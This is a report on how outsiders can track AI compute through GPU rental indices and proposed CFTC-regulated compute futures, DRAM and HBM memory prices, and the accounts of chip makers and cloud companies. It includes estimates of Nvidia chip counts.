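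| Exchange | Index publisher | Prices behind the index | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME | Silicon Data | On-demand rentals from neoclouds | Under CFTC review |
| ICE | Ornn | Completed spot rentals | Announced |
| Nodal | Compute Desk | Private contracts for reserved capacity | Announced |
| Perpetuals (Cyprus) | Compute Desk | Private contracts for reserved capacity | Trading |

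Architect's network with Compute Desk is meant to support delivery of actual GPU capacity, but the CFTC expects most compute derivatives to settle in cash at first because delivery is difficult.

### What a futures curve would add

With 36 monthly contracts for each chip, an observer could plot the price for each month as a curve. Today's rent shows how scarce GPUs are now, while the curve would also reflect what traders expect about chip deliveries, new data centres and demand for AI. If a fire stopped production at a large chip factory, the curve would show whether traders expected a short disruption, with prices rising only for the next six months, or a long one, with prices for two years ahead rising as well.

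Observers could learn more from compute futures than from futures on a storable commodity. A trader who expects copper to become expensive can buy it now and keep it, which raises today's price too. Nobody can store an unused GPU-hour, so the price for next June can be far above or below today's. The CFTC cites electricity as an earlier example of a commodity that can't be stored.

The CFTC also quotes Federico Bandi's *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (2026), which argues that compute prices reflect the cost of chips, energy and data centres on the supply side and the value of training and running models on the demand side. A high futures price for 2028 would therefore be as ambiguous as a high rental price today, since either high costs or strong demand could explain it.

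A futures price is also not a pure forecast. It has two parts:

futures price = expected index value at settlement + risk premium

Suppose everyone expects the index to be $2.80 next June. Neoclouds with loans to repay might still sell June contracts at $2.60 to be certain of their income, and speculators might refuse to pay more because they could lose money. The risk premium is then −$0.20, and a government that treated $2.60 as the market's forecast would expect lower rents than anyone in the market does. If most of the hedging came from developers worried about rising rents, the premium could be positive.

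Economists can estimate the premium by comparing many years of futures prices with the index values at which the contracts later settled, but compute has no such history. For now, a sudden change in the curve after news would be easier to interpret than its level, because the premium probably changes less in a day than expectations do. The H100 curve may also slope downwards simply because the chip is getting older, in which case the slope would be weak evidence about overall demand for AI.

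### What the CFTC asked

The CFTC issued its request for comment on 19 August 2026. The request explains how the CFTC would judge these contracts under existing rules, and it contains no new ones. An exchange can list a contract either by certifying to the CFTC that the contract complies with the law or by asking for approval. In both cases the contract must not be "readily susceptible to manipulation".

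The CFTC's preliminary view is that compute prices form mainly in opaque deals between two parties, that dominant companies may have enough pricing power to manipulate the market, and that prices differ widely between providers, regions and types of contract. Compute may therefore not yet be standardised or liquid enough to support futures in the usual way.

The problem is that the rentals an index can observe are a much smaller market than total compute. Bandi estimates that the chips installed at the end of 2025 provide services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year, or 1.4% to 4.0% of US GDP, but this estimate covers the whole installed stock, much of which its owners use themselves.

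For cash-settled contracts, CFTC guidance sets four tests for the settlement price:

- **Reliable:** it accurately reflects what people pay in the underlying market.
- **Acceptable:** companies in that market are willing to use it commercially.
- **Publicly available:** traders can see it.
- **Timely:** it is recent enough to reflect the market at settlement.

The underlying market must also be liquid and hard to manipulate. Silicon Data's index is public and daily, so it should easily meet the criteria for availability and timeliness. Its reliability is harder to establish, since its price points may include advertised rates. The CFTC asks whether any existing series meets all its criteria and what it should do if none does.

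The request also covers the possibility that a provider could move an index by shifting capacity between venues, which is less obvious than changing posted rates. Suppose an index averages the hourly price of rentals on one marketplace, where 60 GPUs rent for $3.00 and 40 for $2.50. The average is $2.80. If the owner of the 40 cheaper GPUs rents them out through another website instead, the average rises to $3.00, although no price has changed and every rental is genuine. An index of completed transactions is as vulnerable to this as an index of posted prices.

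A provider could also time its rentals. If the index counts only deals made between certain hours, the provider can wait until those hours end to accept a low offer.

The CFTC asks whether exchanges should have information-sharing arrangements with every provider and rental venue whose prices enter a settlement index. Such arrangements could matter even to governments that never look at futures prices, because they might let a regulator see rental records that are now private. They would cover only the companies behind the index, but could reveal the quantities that published prices leave out.

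### Two opposite effects on the index

Futures reward people for finding the right price. A trader who discovers that a large data centre will open six months late can buy contracts for those months before others find out. This pushes the price up, which gives anyone watching the market a hint that supply will be tighter. Traders who are wrong lose money, unlike people who answer a price survey.

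The same contracts reward people for distorting the index. In the CF Benchmarks example, a provider could move the index from $3.00 to $3.225 for $150 an hour. On a contract of CME's size, the increase would be worth 730 × $0.225 = $164.25.

If the contract settled on one day's index value, the provider would lose $3,600 in rent and would need 22 contracts to make a profit. If it settled on a monthly average, the provider would have to keep its prices high all month. It would lose $109,500 and need 667 contracts, which cover about $1.5 million of compute at $3.00 per GPU-hour. Distorting the index costs the same however many contracts the provider holds, so any further contracts add to its profit.

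CME's contracts would settle on Silicon Data's index, which has different rules, so these figures only give a sense of scale. The provider would also have to find people willing to sell it the contracts at $3.00, and it would risk prosecution. Still, the calculation suggests that averaging over a month makes manipulation about 30 times as expensive as using a single day. It also suggests that limiting the number of contracts one trader may hold would help. With a limit of 500 contracts, the month-long scheme would lose money, although the one-day scheme would still be profitable. The CFTC asks how exchanges should estimate the supply of compute to decide whether such limits are necessary.

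Which effect is stronger may change over time. A new futures market with few contracts offers little reward for manipulation, but it also attracts few well-informed traders. As the market grows, manipulation and informed trading both become more rewarding. The risk of manipulation is greatest if the futures market becomes much larger than the rental market behind the index, because a small amount of rental business then determines large payments.

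Futures might also change how providers do business. The CFTC asks whether futures would affect the rates providers post, how they structure private contracts and what they disclose about spare capacity. An index that worked well as a neutral measure could therefore become less accurate once futures depended on it, which would affect even a government that used the index without trading.

Futures prices could also help a government detect such distortion. If someone raises the index only for settlement, the price of the contract about to expire should rise while prices for later months barely move. A shortage that traders expect to be brief would produce the same pattern, so an investigator would have to check whether GPUs were available at the posted rates.

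### The comments

*CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported in late October that the CFTC had received more than 100 responses. Andrawes Bahou, the chief executive of Compute Desk, gave one of the strongest warnings, telling the CFTC that indices based on on-demand and short-term rentals were very likely to be manipulated (金融界, *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年*, 2026). He argued that these markets have few prices and little trading, so it takes little money to move them.

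The calculation above supports his point, but he is also criticising his competitors. Silicon Data and Ornn use on-demand or spot prices, while Compute Desk uses private contracts for large amounts of reserved capacity. These contracts cost more to fake, because a false one-year contract for 1,000 H100s at $2.35 per GPU-hour would commit the renter to paying about $20.6 million.

That protection disappears if the two parties are secretly affiliated. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, sees practical value in compute futures but warns that related companies could trade with each other to create an impression of demand. Because reserved contracts are private, outsiders would struggle to detect this.

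Ornn wants the CFTC to rely on existing law to regulate compute derivatives. Lai (2026) reports in *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives* that the company argues a principles-based application of that law would let well-designed contracts develop and still protect against manipulation. This would be quicker than writing special rules for compute. But the existing principles do not specify how many transactions or independent providers an index needs, and the CFTC asks for suggestions on both.

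The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that without a US market, price discovery could move to scattered platforms or offshore. The launch in Cyprus shows that this can happen, but it is not yet clear whether much trading will follow. Governments could still see the prices from an offshore market, but the US would mainly lose the power to inspect the records behind them.

Supporters outside the comment process stress the benefits for investment. When CME Group (2026) first announced its futures, Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, said that the lack of a way to hedge had held back spending on data centres. *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?* (Kutler, 2026) reports Wilson's view that such instruments would reduce the cost of capital. Lenders that accept GPUs as collateral could use futures prices to value them.

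The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, is also in favour. Markets Media's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing Compute Derivatives* (2026) quotes him as saying that America "cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute". Hostility to the product is therefore an unlikely reason for the delay, which suggests that the CFTC takes the problems with the indices seriously.

### Traders who own part of an index company

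DRW and Jump Trading, which both own stakes in Silicon Data, intend to trade the futures that settle on its indices. 金融界, citing an October report by Bloomberg, writes that Jump has set up a team to trade compute with its own money and plans to act as a market maker, continuously offering to buy and sell the contracts. DRW plans to use three trading teams. It has decided to trade the Silicon Data products but has not decided whether to trade other compute futures.

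An investor in an index company could profit unfairly by learning the index's value before publication, or by pressing for a change in method that helped its own positions. There is no public evidence that DRW or Jump has done either. They have reasons not to, since their stakes would lose value if customers stopped trusting the index. A market maker also usually tries to balance its purchases and sales, so it has less to gain from a price move in one direction. But this is less reassuring for a firm that also trades for its own profit, as Jump plans to do.

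Carmen Li, Silicon Data's founder and chief executive, told reporters in September that extra regulatory review is normal for a new derivatives market, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). She has also said that futures cannot fix weak demand or poor investment decisions, but can help companies separate price risk from their other business risks. Neither statement addresses the concern about ownership. Silicon Data could address it by publishing who sees its data before release, who can approve changes to its method, and whether investors have any part in either.

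### The delay and CME's complaint

In August, CME Group (2026) set 5 October as the launch date for its compute futures, subject to regulatory review. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, soon complained about the length of the review. He objected that Kalshi, a prediction-market company, already offered a similar product, according to *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026).

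If the two products depend on equally weak indices, selling one of them on a prediction market does not remove the risk of manipulation, and the CFTC would need a good reason to treat them differently. But they may differ in size, in how they settle or in who trades them. A later Financial Times report still listed Kalshi among the companies planning compute futures.

CME also has a wider dispute with the regulator. According to Reuters' *Trump administration's embrace of "perp" futures sets off risk alarms*, CME is suing the CFTC over the approval of cryptocurrency perpetual futures, which never expire. CME says the CFTC misclassified them and created unfair competition from newer companies, including Kalshi. Duffy's complaint is therefore partly about market share as well as fair treatment.

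On 21 September, the CFTC told CME that its compute contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and extended the review by 45 days, to 9 November. 정 (2026) noted in *엔비디아 GPU도 원유처럼 선물거래⋯美 당국, 출시 연기* that ICE had not given a launch date for its own contracts either. Basar (2026) reported in *CME on Track for Record Year* that in late October Duffy still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later".

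The CFTC then asked for more time. In a letter of 4 November, CME agreed to another 60 days, which would move the deadline to 8 January 2027, on the condition that no other regulated exchange could list a similar contract in the meantime. This condition would prevent the unequal treatment that Duffy had complained about, but it would also protect CME's advantage of being first.

The Financial Times reported in November that the extension would last at least 60 days and that the CFTC planned more meetings with index providers. A person familiar with the decision told the newspaper that the regulator wanted the market to have a sound basis from the start and would not let Wall Street rush it.

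## Memory-chip prices

A hyperscaler that runs AI models on its own chips pays no rent, so its demand does not appear in a GPU rental price index. But it still needs memory for those chips and competes for it with phone and computer makers, so memory prices can respond to AI demand that rental prices do not reflect. Memory prices also respond to factory problems, stockpiling and the decisions of three dominant sellers.

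### How AI demand reaches ordinary memory

DRAM is the working memory in computers, phones and servers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a type of DRAM with stacked layers that transfers large amounts of data quickly (Libnanews, *AMR Price*, 2026). AI chips need HBM because a large model does not fit on the processor. The chip has to read the model from memory repeatedly as it generates text, and with slower memory it would sit idle much of the time.

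Memory makers produce HBM and ordinary DRAM from the same silicon wafers, so making more HBM leaves less capacity for ordinary DRAM until they build new factories. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in July 2026 that HBM and another AI server product were using more wafer capacity and tightening the supply of standard server memory. TrendForce is the research firm that supplies most of the memory prices quoted in the press.

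AI companies also buy ordinary memory directly. According to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026), AI agents rely more on general-purpose processors, and server designs are moving from about one such processor for every four GPUs towards one for every GPU. These processors use ordinary DRAM, mostly DDR5, the current standard.

High prices for ordinary memory can reduce the supply of HBM. I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* reports that HBM3e, a recent generation of HBM, used to cost four to five times as much as server DDR5. As that gap narrowed in late 2025, some makers moved capacity back to DDR5, which let them charge more for HBM. A rise in either price can therefore push up the other.

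### Spot and contract prices

Memory has a spot price, for immediate sale, and a contract price, which buyers and makers negotiate for deliveries over a coming period. TrendForce publishes both through its division DRAMeXchange.

Only 5–10% of DRAM output reaches the spot market, according to DRAMeXchange's *FAQ*. The buyers are mainly companies that assemble chips into memory modules. DRAMeXchange's *Price Information Center* says it updates spot prices three times a day, mostly from actual transactions, and also uses bids and offers for chips that rarely trade. DRAMeXchange has its own trading department, which lets it see real deals but could also give it a commercial interest in the price.

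DRAMeXchange surveys chip makers, distributors and computer manufacturers about contract prices, combines their answers with its own observations, and calls the result an "estimate and assessment". Because individual prices are confidential, it publishes only a high, a low and an average, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. It publishes computer and server memory prices monthly and phone memory prices quarterly, though TrendForce usually summarises contract prices as a change from the previous quarter.

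The contract series leaves out special deals with strategic customers, who may well include the largest buyers of memory for AI. DRAMeXchange's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases; Server DRAM Contract Prices Expected to Rise* (2026) reports that several US cloud companies have signed multi-year agreements that limit price rises. Such limits covered almost half of memory purchases in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Megaobzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти* (2026). If DRAMeXchange excludes these agreements, its series shows only what other buyers pay. If it includes them, the limits lower the average price, which then understates demand.

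Quoted prices may differ greatly from average prices. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* gives an October 2026 contract price of $27.50 for an eight-gigabit chip of the older DDR4 standard, or $3.44 per gigabit. It gives an average of $1.90 per gigabit for all DRAM, even though that average includes expensive HBM.

Spot prices react faster than contract prices, but they can mislead. In July 2019, spot prices rose by 24% while the contract price of a common DDR4 module fell by 10.5%, from $28.50 to $25.50. I-Connect007's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways* (2019) attributes the fall to high stocks and weak demand. Spot and contract prices diverged again in November 2026. GSMinfo's *Ціни на пам’ять DDR4 нарешті почали знижуватися після рекордного подорожчання* (2026) reports that the spot price of an eight-gigabit DDR4 chip fell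 by about 7% in three weeks, to $43.32. That was still 58% above October's contract price, so contract prices could keep rising even as spot prices fell.

### The price rise of 2025 and 2026

TrendForce did not foresee the shortage. In September 2025, its *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) still forecast that prices would decline in the first half of 2026. On 29 October, its *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast for the fourth-quarter increase in ordinary DRAM contract prices from 8–13% to 18–23%, but the actual increase was 45–50%.

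The next forecast also proved too low. In January, Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reported that TrendForce expected contract prices to rise a further 55–60% in the first quarter. By late February the forecast was 90–95%, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). If the later forecast was right, they nearly tripled in six months.

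The increases then slowed. In DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), TrendForce forecast a rise of 13–18% for the third quarter because computer and phone makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford. In EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), it forecast 10–15% for the fourth quarter and expected quarterly rises to shrink from 5–10% at the start of 2027 to 0–5% at the end. News reports often present such forecasts alongside settled prices. A government that treated the October 2025 forecast as a measurement would have underestimated the increase by more than half.

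TrendForce attributes the late-2025 surge mainly to AI. Cloud companies were expanding from training models to running them for customers, and they ordered memory for general-purpose servers as well as for AI servers. Other buyers then had to accept higher prices to keep their share of supply.

The prices memory makers received rose more slowly than contract prices. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TrendForce's combined contract price for ordinary DRAM and HBM rose by 50–55%, while average selling prices rose by about 40% at Samsung, about 25% at SK hynix and 17% at Micron. TrendForce attributes Micron's smaller increase to its earlier negotiations. Contract prices may therefore be a better guide to current scarcity than to what buyers have paid over a whole quarter.

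Retail prices are the easiest for outsiders to check. Tom's Hardware's *RAM price tracking 2026* (2026) found that 32-gigabyte DDR5 kits costing $100–200 in October 2025 sold for at least $430 around Black Friday 2026. But retail prices also depend on retailers' margins.

### What official indices confirm

The Bank of Korea's monthly export price index includes a separate figure for DRAM, which is a useful check because the two largest DRAM makers, Samsung and SK hynix, are South Korean. In March 2026, DRAM export prices were 21.8% higher than in February and 167.4% higher than a year earlier, according to Financial News' *Export and import prices see biggest jump in 28 years* (2026). Financial News' *Semiconductors Defy the Falling Won* (2026) reports that by July the monthly increase had slowed to 6.6%, but the annual increase had reached 270.3%.

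These figures support TrendForce's account of a very large rise that slowed from the middle of 2026. The index also recorded the previous slump, and Asia Business Daily's *Import Price Index Rises for Two Consecutive Months* reports a fall of 16.2% in October 2022.

Monthly changes in export and contract prices can look more similar than they are. For October 2026, 박 (2026), in *10월 수출물량 43.9% 급증…반도체 호조에 증가율 역대 최고*, reports a 5.5% increase in DRAM export prices, while the DDR4 contract price rose 5.8%. But the won strengthened by about 1.6% against the dollar that month, so if the 5.5% is in won, like the main index, export prices rose about 7% in dollars. The two series also cover different products, and they are not fully independent because both depend on prices charged by the same two companies.

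The US Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes producer and import price indices for semiconductors. Its broad semiconductor indices combine memory with other chips, so they are a weaker test of a DRAM series than the Korean figure.

### HBM prices are mostly estimates

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the most informative type of memory for tracking AI, but it has the least price data. DRAMeXchange lists spot and contract price series for computer, server, phone and graphics memory, but none for HBM. Makers sell HBM to a few large buyers under private contracts, and TrendForce reports its price mainly as part of a combined price with ordinary DRAM.

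Outsiders can't work out the price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the combined price of HBM and ordinary DRAM without knowing the quantities. If ordinary DRAM costs $1 per gigabit and HBM costs $4, for example, an increase in HBM's share of output from 10% to 15% raises the average price from $1.30 to $1.45, or about 12%, although neither price has changed. Such a shift may explain why the combined price rose faster than the price of ordinary DRAM in late 2025, even though Evertiq describes HBM contract prices as less volatile.

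Analysts publish estimates of the HBM price. For HBM4, the newest generation, TrendForce estimates a price of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes, and TechRadar says the price is heading towards $4. The top of TrendForce's range is almost twice the bottom, so a government could not use it to detect a moderate change in demand for AI chips.

### When the sellers fix the price

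Samsung, SK hynix and Micron together had 90.5% of DRAM revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025. A false answer to TrendForce's survey could distort the published price, though other respondents might contradict it. A more serious risk is that so few sellers could move the actual price, which every respondent would then report correctly.

DRAM makers have fixed prices before. US prosecutors investigating prices from April 1999 to June 2002 found that companies had co-ordinated them through emails, phone calls and meetings, according to Fox News' *Samsung Pleads Guilty in Price Fixing Case*. Samsung quoted prices that followed the secret agreement and exchanged sales information to check that the others were complying (InternetNews' *Samsung Pleads Guilty to Price Fixing*).

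The US Department of Justice lists fines of $160 million for Infineon in October 2004, $185 million for Hynix in May 2005 and $300 million for Samsung that November. Elpida agreed in January 2006 to plead guilty and pay $84 million. According to a separate department statement, four Infineon executives served prison terms of four to six months. Micron avoided prosecution by co-operating under a leniency programme. Today's three leading makers, Samsung, SK hynix (then Hynix) and Micron, were all involved in the case.

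A research firm that accurately recorded every DRAM sale in those years would still have published a rigged price. Protections such as medians and averages over time make a GPU index harder to manipulate, but they don't correct for sellers fixing the prices themselves. The four fines total $729 million, about 0.4% of the industry's $192.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A modern fine would probably be larger, but so would a cartel's profits.

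The old convictions are not evidence that the makers are colluding now. They may not need to, because three companies that each expand slowly can keep prices high without an agreement. Evertiq's January report says suppliers were maintaining "disciplined output strategies" while cloud companies competed for capacity.

### Separating AI demand from other causes

Memory prices rose and fell long before the current AI boom. I-Connect007's *Overall DRAM Market to See Upward Price Trajectory Through 2017* (2017) attributed that year's rise mainly to a lack of major factory expansion and to problems producing enough working chips with the newest processes. After Micron's average DRAM price fell by almost half in its 2023 financial year, the company cut investment and wafer production. Its average price rose by just over 10% the next year, according to Libnanews.

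Stockpiling can also raise prices temporarily. TrendForce figures on TechPowerUp show that module makers had built up 11 to 17 weeks of DRAM stocks by the second quarter of 2024. Consumer demand did not recover as they had expected, and spot prices for consumer memory fell by more than 30% from the previous quarter.

An observer can distinguish these causes by looking at quantities as well as prices. The table shows the pattern each would usually produce when prices are rising.

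| Main cause | DRAM production | Buyers' stocks | Phone and computer sales | Share of memory going to AI and servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI demand | Steady or rising | Low | Flat or falling | Rising |
| Production cuts | Falling | Falling | Any | Little change |
| Stockpiling | Steady | Rising | Flat | Depends on who is stockpiling |
| Phone or computer demand | Steady or rising | Low | Rising | Falling |

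The evidence from late 2026 fits the first row best. TrendForce figures that 24/7 Wall St. (2026) cites in *PC DRAM prices jump 13%-18% in Q4 as notebook demand collapses* show that notebook shipments fell 14% in the third quarter and were expected to fall another 9% in the fourth, so computer sales can't explain the price rise. Makers were also moving capacity to server memory, and *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the Bank of Korea linked the country's memory export boom to US investment in AI.

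But some of the increase probably had other causes. Megaobzor's *Дефицит оперативной памяти будет сохранен до конца 2026 года* (2026) reports that computer makers kept buying more DRAM despite weak sales because they expected shortages in 2027. AI is still an indirect cause of this stockpiling if the buyers fear losing supply to data centres.

The role of production is harder to judge. TechRadar cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that third-quarter DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew by only about 4%. That growth rules out a large cut over the year, but makers may still have chosen to expand slowly. Slow growth is also consistent with full factories, because HBM needs more wafer area per gigabit than ordinary DRAM. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that makers were restricting shipments and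 that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. The sources are unnamed, and sellers benefit when buyers expect a shortage. Data on how many wafers each maker processes for each product would help show whether HBM was displacing ordinary memory or makers were limiting production.

Memory prices can rise entirely because of AI demand without AI companies getting more compute. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory, including the flash chips used for storage, will grow from 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 to 68% in 2027, while their total spending rises by 50%. For every $100 they spend in 2026, $53 goes to things other than memory, such as processors, buildings and power equipment. In 2027, that would fall to $48 out of $150.

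## Company accounts: chip revenue and capital spending

Memory prices show how hard data centres are competing for supplies, but not how many AI chips they have bought. The best public evidence of that number comes from the accounts of the companies that make, sell and buy the chips. These accounts are more trustworthy than a price survey because the companies risk prosecution if they publish false figures. But the accounts are in dollars, and when outsiders use them to estimate the number of chips, their highest estimate is almost twice their lowest.

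### What companies must publish

Taiwan's Securities and Exchange Act requires listed companies to publish each month's revenue by the tenth of the following month. TSMC (2026), which manufactures chips for Nvidia, Apple and many other designers, published its August revenue on 10 September. Auditors review TSMC's quarterly accounts and audit its annual ones, but they do not check the monthly figures before publication.

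US companies report every quarter. An outside accountant reviews the quarterly accounts, mainly by questioning managers and comparing figures, and does a full audit once a year. Companies usually publish their results first in a press release filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. For example, Nvidia's chief financial officer signed the filing that carried the results in NVIDIA (2025).

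| Company | Figure | Frequency | Recent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Revenue | Monthly | NT$586.9 billion (October 2026) |
| Nvidia | Data-centre revenue | Quarterly | $107.6 billion (quarter to 25 October 2026) |
| Nvidia | Commitments to buy supplies and capacity | Quarterly | $390 billion (25 October 2026) |
| Amazon | Capital spending | Quarterly | About $131 billion (2025) |
| Microsoft | Capital spending, including finance leases | Quarterly | About $118 billion (2025) |
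| Alphabet | Capital spending | Quarterly | About $91 billion (2025) |
| Meta | Capital spending, including finance lease payments | Quarterly | About $72 billion (2025) |

The penalties for lying in company accounts are severe. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an executive who wilfully certifies a false quarterly or annual report can receive up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine. Taiwan's law punishes false statements in the documents that companies must publish with three to ten years in prison.

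Actual penalties have been much smaller. In 2020, the server maker Super Micro paid $17.5 million to settle SEC charges that it had booked sales too early. In 2022, Nvidia paid $5.5 million to settle charges that it had not told investors how much cryptocurrency miners contributed to the growth of its gaming revenue. Nvidia's sales were real and only the explanation for them was missing, so anyone tracking AI could misread a company's revenue even when the figures are accurate.

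Remarks on calls with investors are weaker evidence than company accounts. According to VectorShift, a website that summarises such calls, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in August 2025 that annual capital spending by the top four hyperscalers had doubled to about $600 billion. The four companies in the table reported about $410 billion for 2025. Huang may have included planned spending or other companies.

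### Reading TSMC's monthly revenue

TSMC's figures are the most frequent, and they reflect an early stage of the supply chain, since TSMC has to make a chip before Nvidia can sell it. In October 2026, TSMC's revenue rose 14.7% from September and 59.7% from a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *TSMC October revenue surges 59.7% YoY to USD 17.61 billion* (2026).

Much of the monthly rise may have been unrelated to AI. *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成* (黃, 2026) attributes it to the season for new iPhones as well as to AI chips. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC posts record quarterly revenue, highest-ever September sales* (2026) reports a similar explanation from analysts for September's sales. Data on manufacturing processes do not separate the two. *TSMC, 10월 매출 5869억 대만달러 '역대 최대'⋯전년比 59.7% 급증* (황, 2026) reports that advanced processes accounted for 79% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter,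 but makers of phone chips use these processes too.

October's record revenue was also in line with TSMC's earlier forecast of $52.3–54.3 billion for the fourth quarter. 黃 calculates that October provided about 34% of the midpoint, almost exactly one month's share. The comparison depends somewhat on the exchange rate. The Tribune converts October's revenue to $17.6 billion, but at the rate TSMC assumed in its forecast it would be about $18.5 billion.

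### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's data-centre revenue is a more direct measure. The company reported $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, up from $89.0 billion in the previous quarter. To estimate the number of chips sold, an outsider has to subtract non-chip revenue and divide the rest by an average chip price.

The largest item to remove from Nvidia's data-centre revenue is networking, the cables and switches that connect chips. In the quarter to October 2025, compute brought in $43.03 billion of the $51.21 billion total, or 84%, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts compute's share at 80–85% in recent years. Epoch AI also assumes that 1–5% of compute revenue comes from software and cloud services.

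The price is harder to determine because Nvidia does not publish one. For Blackwell chips sold in racks, Epoch AI estimates $33,000–42,000 for the B200 and $38,000–49,000 for the newer B300. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, contributed nearly $20 billion to revenue in the October quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Rubin chips probably cost more, and memory prices have risen sharply since Epoch AI made its estimates. The calculation below therefore assumes an average of $35,000 to $60,000 per chip.

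| Step | Lowest count | Highest count |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre revenue | $107.6 billion | $107.6 billion |
| Compute's share | 80% | 85% |
| Hardware's share of compute | 95% | 99% |
| Revenue from hardware | $81.8 billion | $90.5 billion |
| Revenue per chip | $60,000 | $35,000 |
| Chips sold | 1.4 million | 2.6 million |

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the price per chip. If Nvidia disclosed its average revenue per chip, the highest estimate would be only about 11% above the lowest.

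Quarterly changes in the number of chips are also uncertain. Data-centre revenue grew by 21% between July and October, but if Rubin raised the average price by 10%, the number of chips grew by only 10%.

Differences in quarter length can also distort growth figures. Nvidia forecasts total revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, 12% more than in the October quarter. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that the next quarter includes an extra week. Because it has 14 weeks instead of 13, the forecast implies that average weekly revenue would grow by only about 4%.

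### How Epoch AI counts chips

Epoch AI uses the same basic method with more detail. It splits Nvidia's compute revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors about its sales, and then divides each model's revenue by a range of prices. For July to September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia sold about 1.03 million AI chips. The simple version of the method, which divides the $43.03 billion of compute revenue for the quarter to October by Epoch AI's Blackwell prices, gives 0.9 to 1.3 million. The two estimates agree, but they share most of their inputs, so their agreement mainly shows that the simple version works.

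Server rack production provides a better check on Epoch AI's estimate of Blackwell chips. Nvidia said on its August 2025 call that it was producing about 1,000 racks a week, according to VectorShift's copy of the call. At 72 chips per rack, that would be about 936,000 chips in 13 weeks. Epoch AI's estimate was 888,000, or 5% lower.

Huang also disclosed that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These errors offset each other, so the total is only 2% too low. But Epoch AI counts each Blackwell chip as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the same estimates understate total compute by about 7%. The Hopper estimate is close partly because Epoch AI calibrated its model to Nvidia's disclosure. Its *Changelog* explains that, after fixing a coding error, Epoch AI raised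 its price assumptions slightly because the corrected model gave more Hopper chips than Nvidia had disclosed.

Accounts can also provide evidence about chips that never reach the rental market. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them from the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements about its AI revenue, then divides that spending by an estimated price per chip, based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. In January 2026, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about which TPU models Google had bought and about Broadcom's margins. Its estimate of the total cost rose by less than 3%, but its estimate of the compute rose by 36%. Outsiders therefore need to know which chips a company bought, as well as how much it spent, to estimate its compute.

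Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip changed even more. Epoch AI had inferred about 2.5 million units from Amazon's data centres, but cut this to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed volumes.

*The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing* (Duprey, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million H100s in the last quarter of 2025, nearly two-thirds of all the AI compute Epoch measured. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, that is about 1.2 million Blackwell chips.

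### Why spending can be a poor measure of compute

Capital spending includes land, buildings and power equipment as well as chips, and Amazon's also includes warehouses. Huang said on the August 2025 call that a large AI data centre costs $50–60 billion per gigawatt and that Nvidia's products make up about 35% of that. Microsoft said that roughly half of its $34.9 billion capital spending in the quarter to September 2025 went on short-lived equipment, mainly GPUs and CPUs. A government that counted the whole amount as chip spending would have overestimated Microsoft's chip purchases by a factor of about two or more.

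Microsoft's figure also included $11.1 billion of finance leases, which are long leases that accounting rules treat much like purchases. Microsoft paid only $19.4 billion in cash for property and equipment that quarter. It counts the full value of a finance lease as capital spending when the lease begins, while Meta counts the repayments as it makes them. For a ten-year lease worth $10 billion, Microsoft would report about $10 billion at once and Meta about $1 billion a year. If a company instead rents capacity from a neocloud, the chips may appear only in the neocloud's capital spending.

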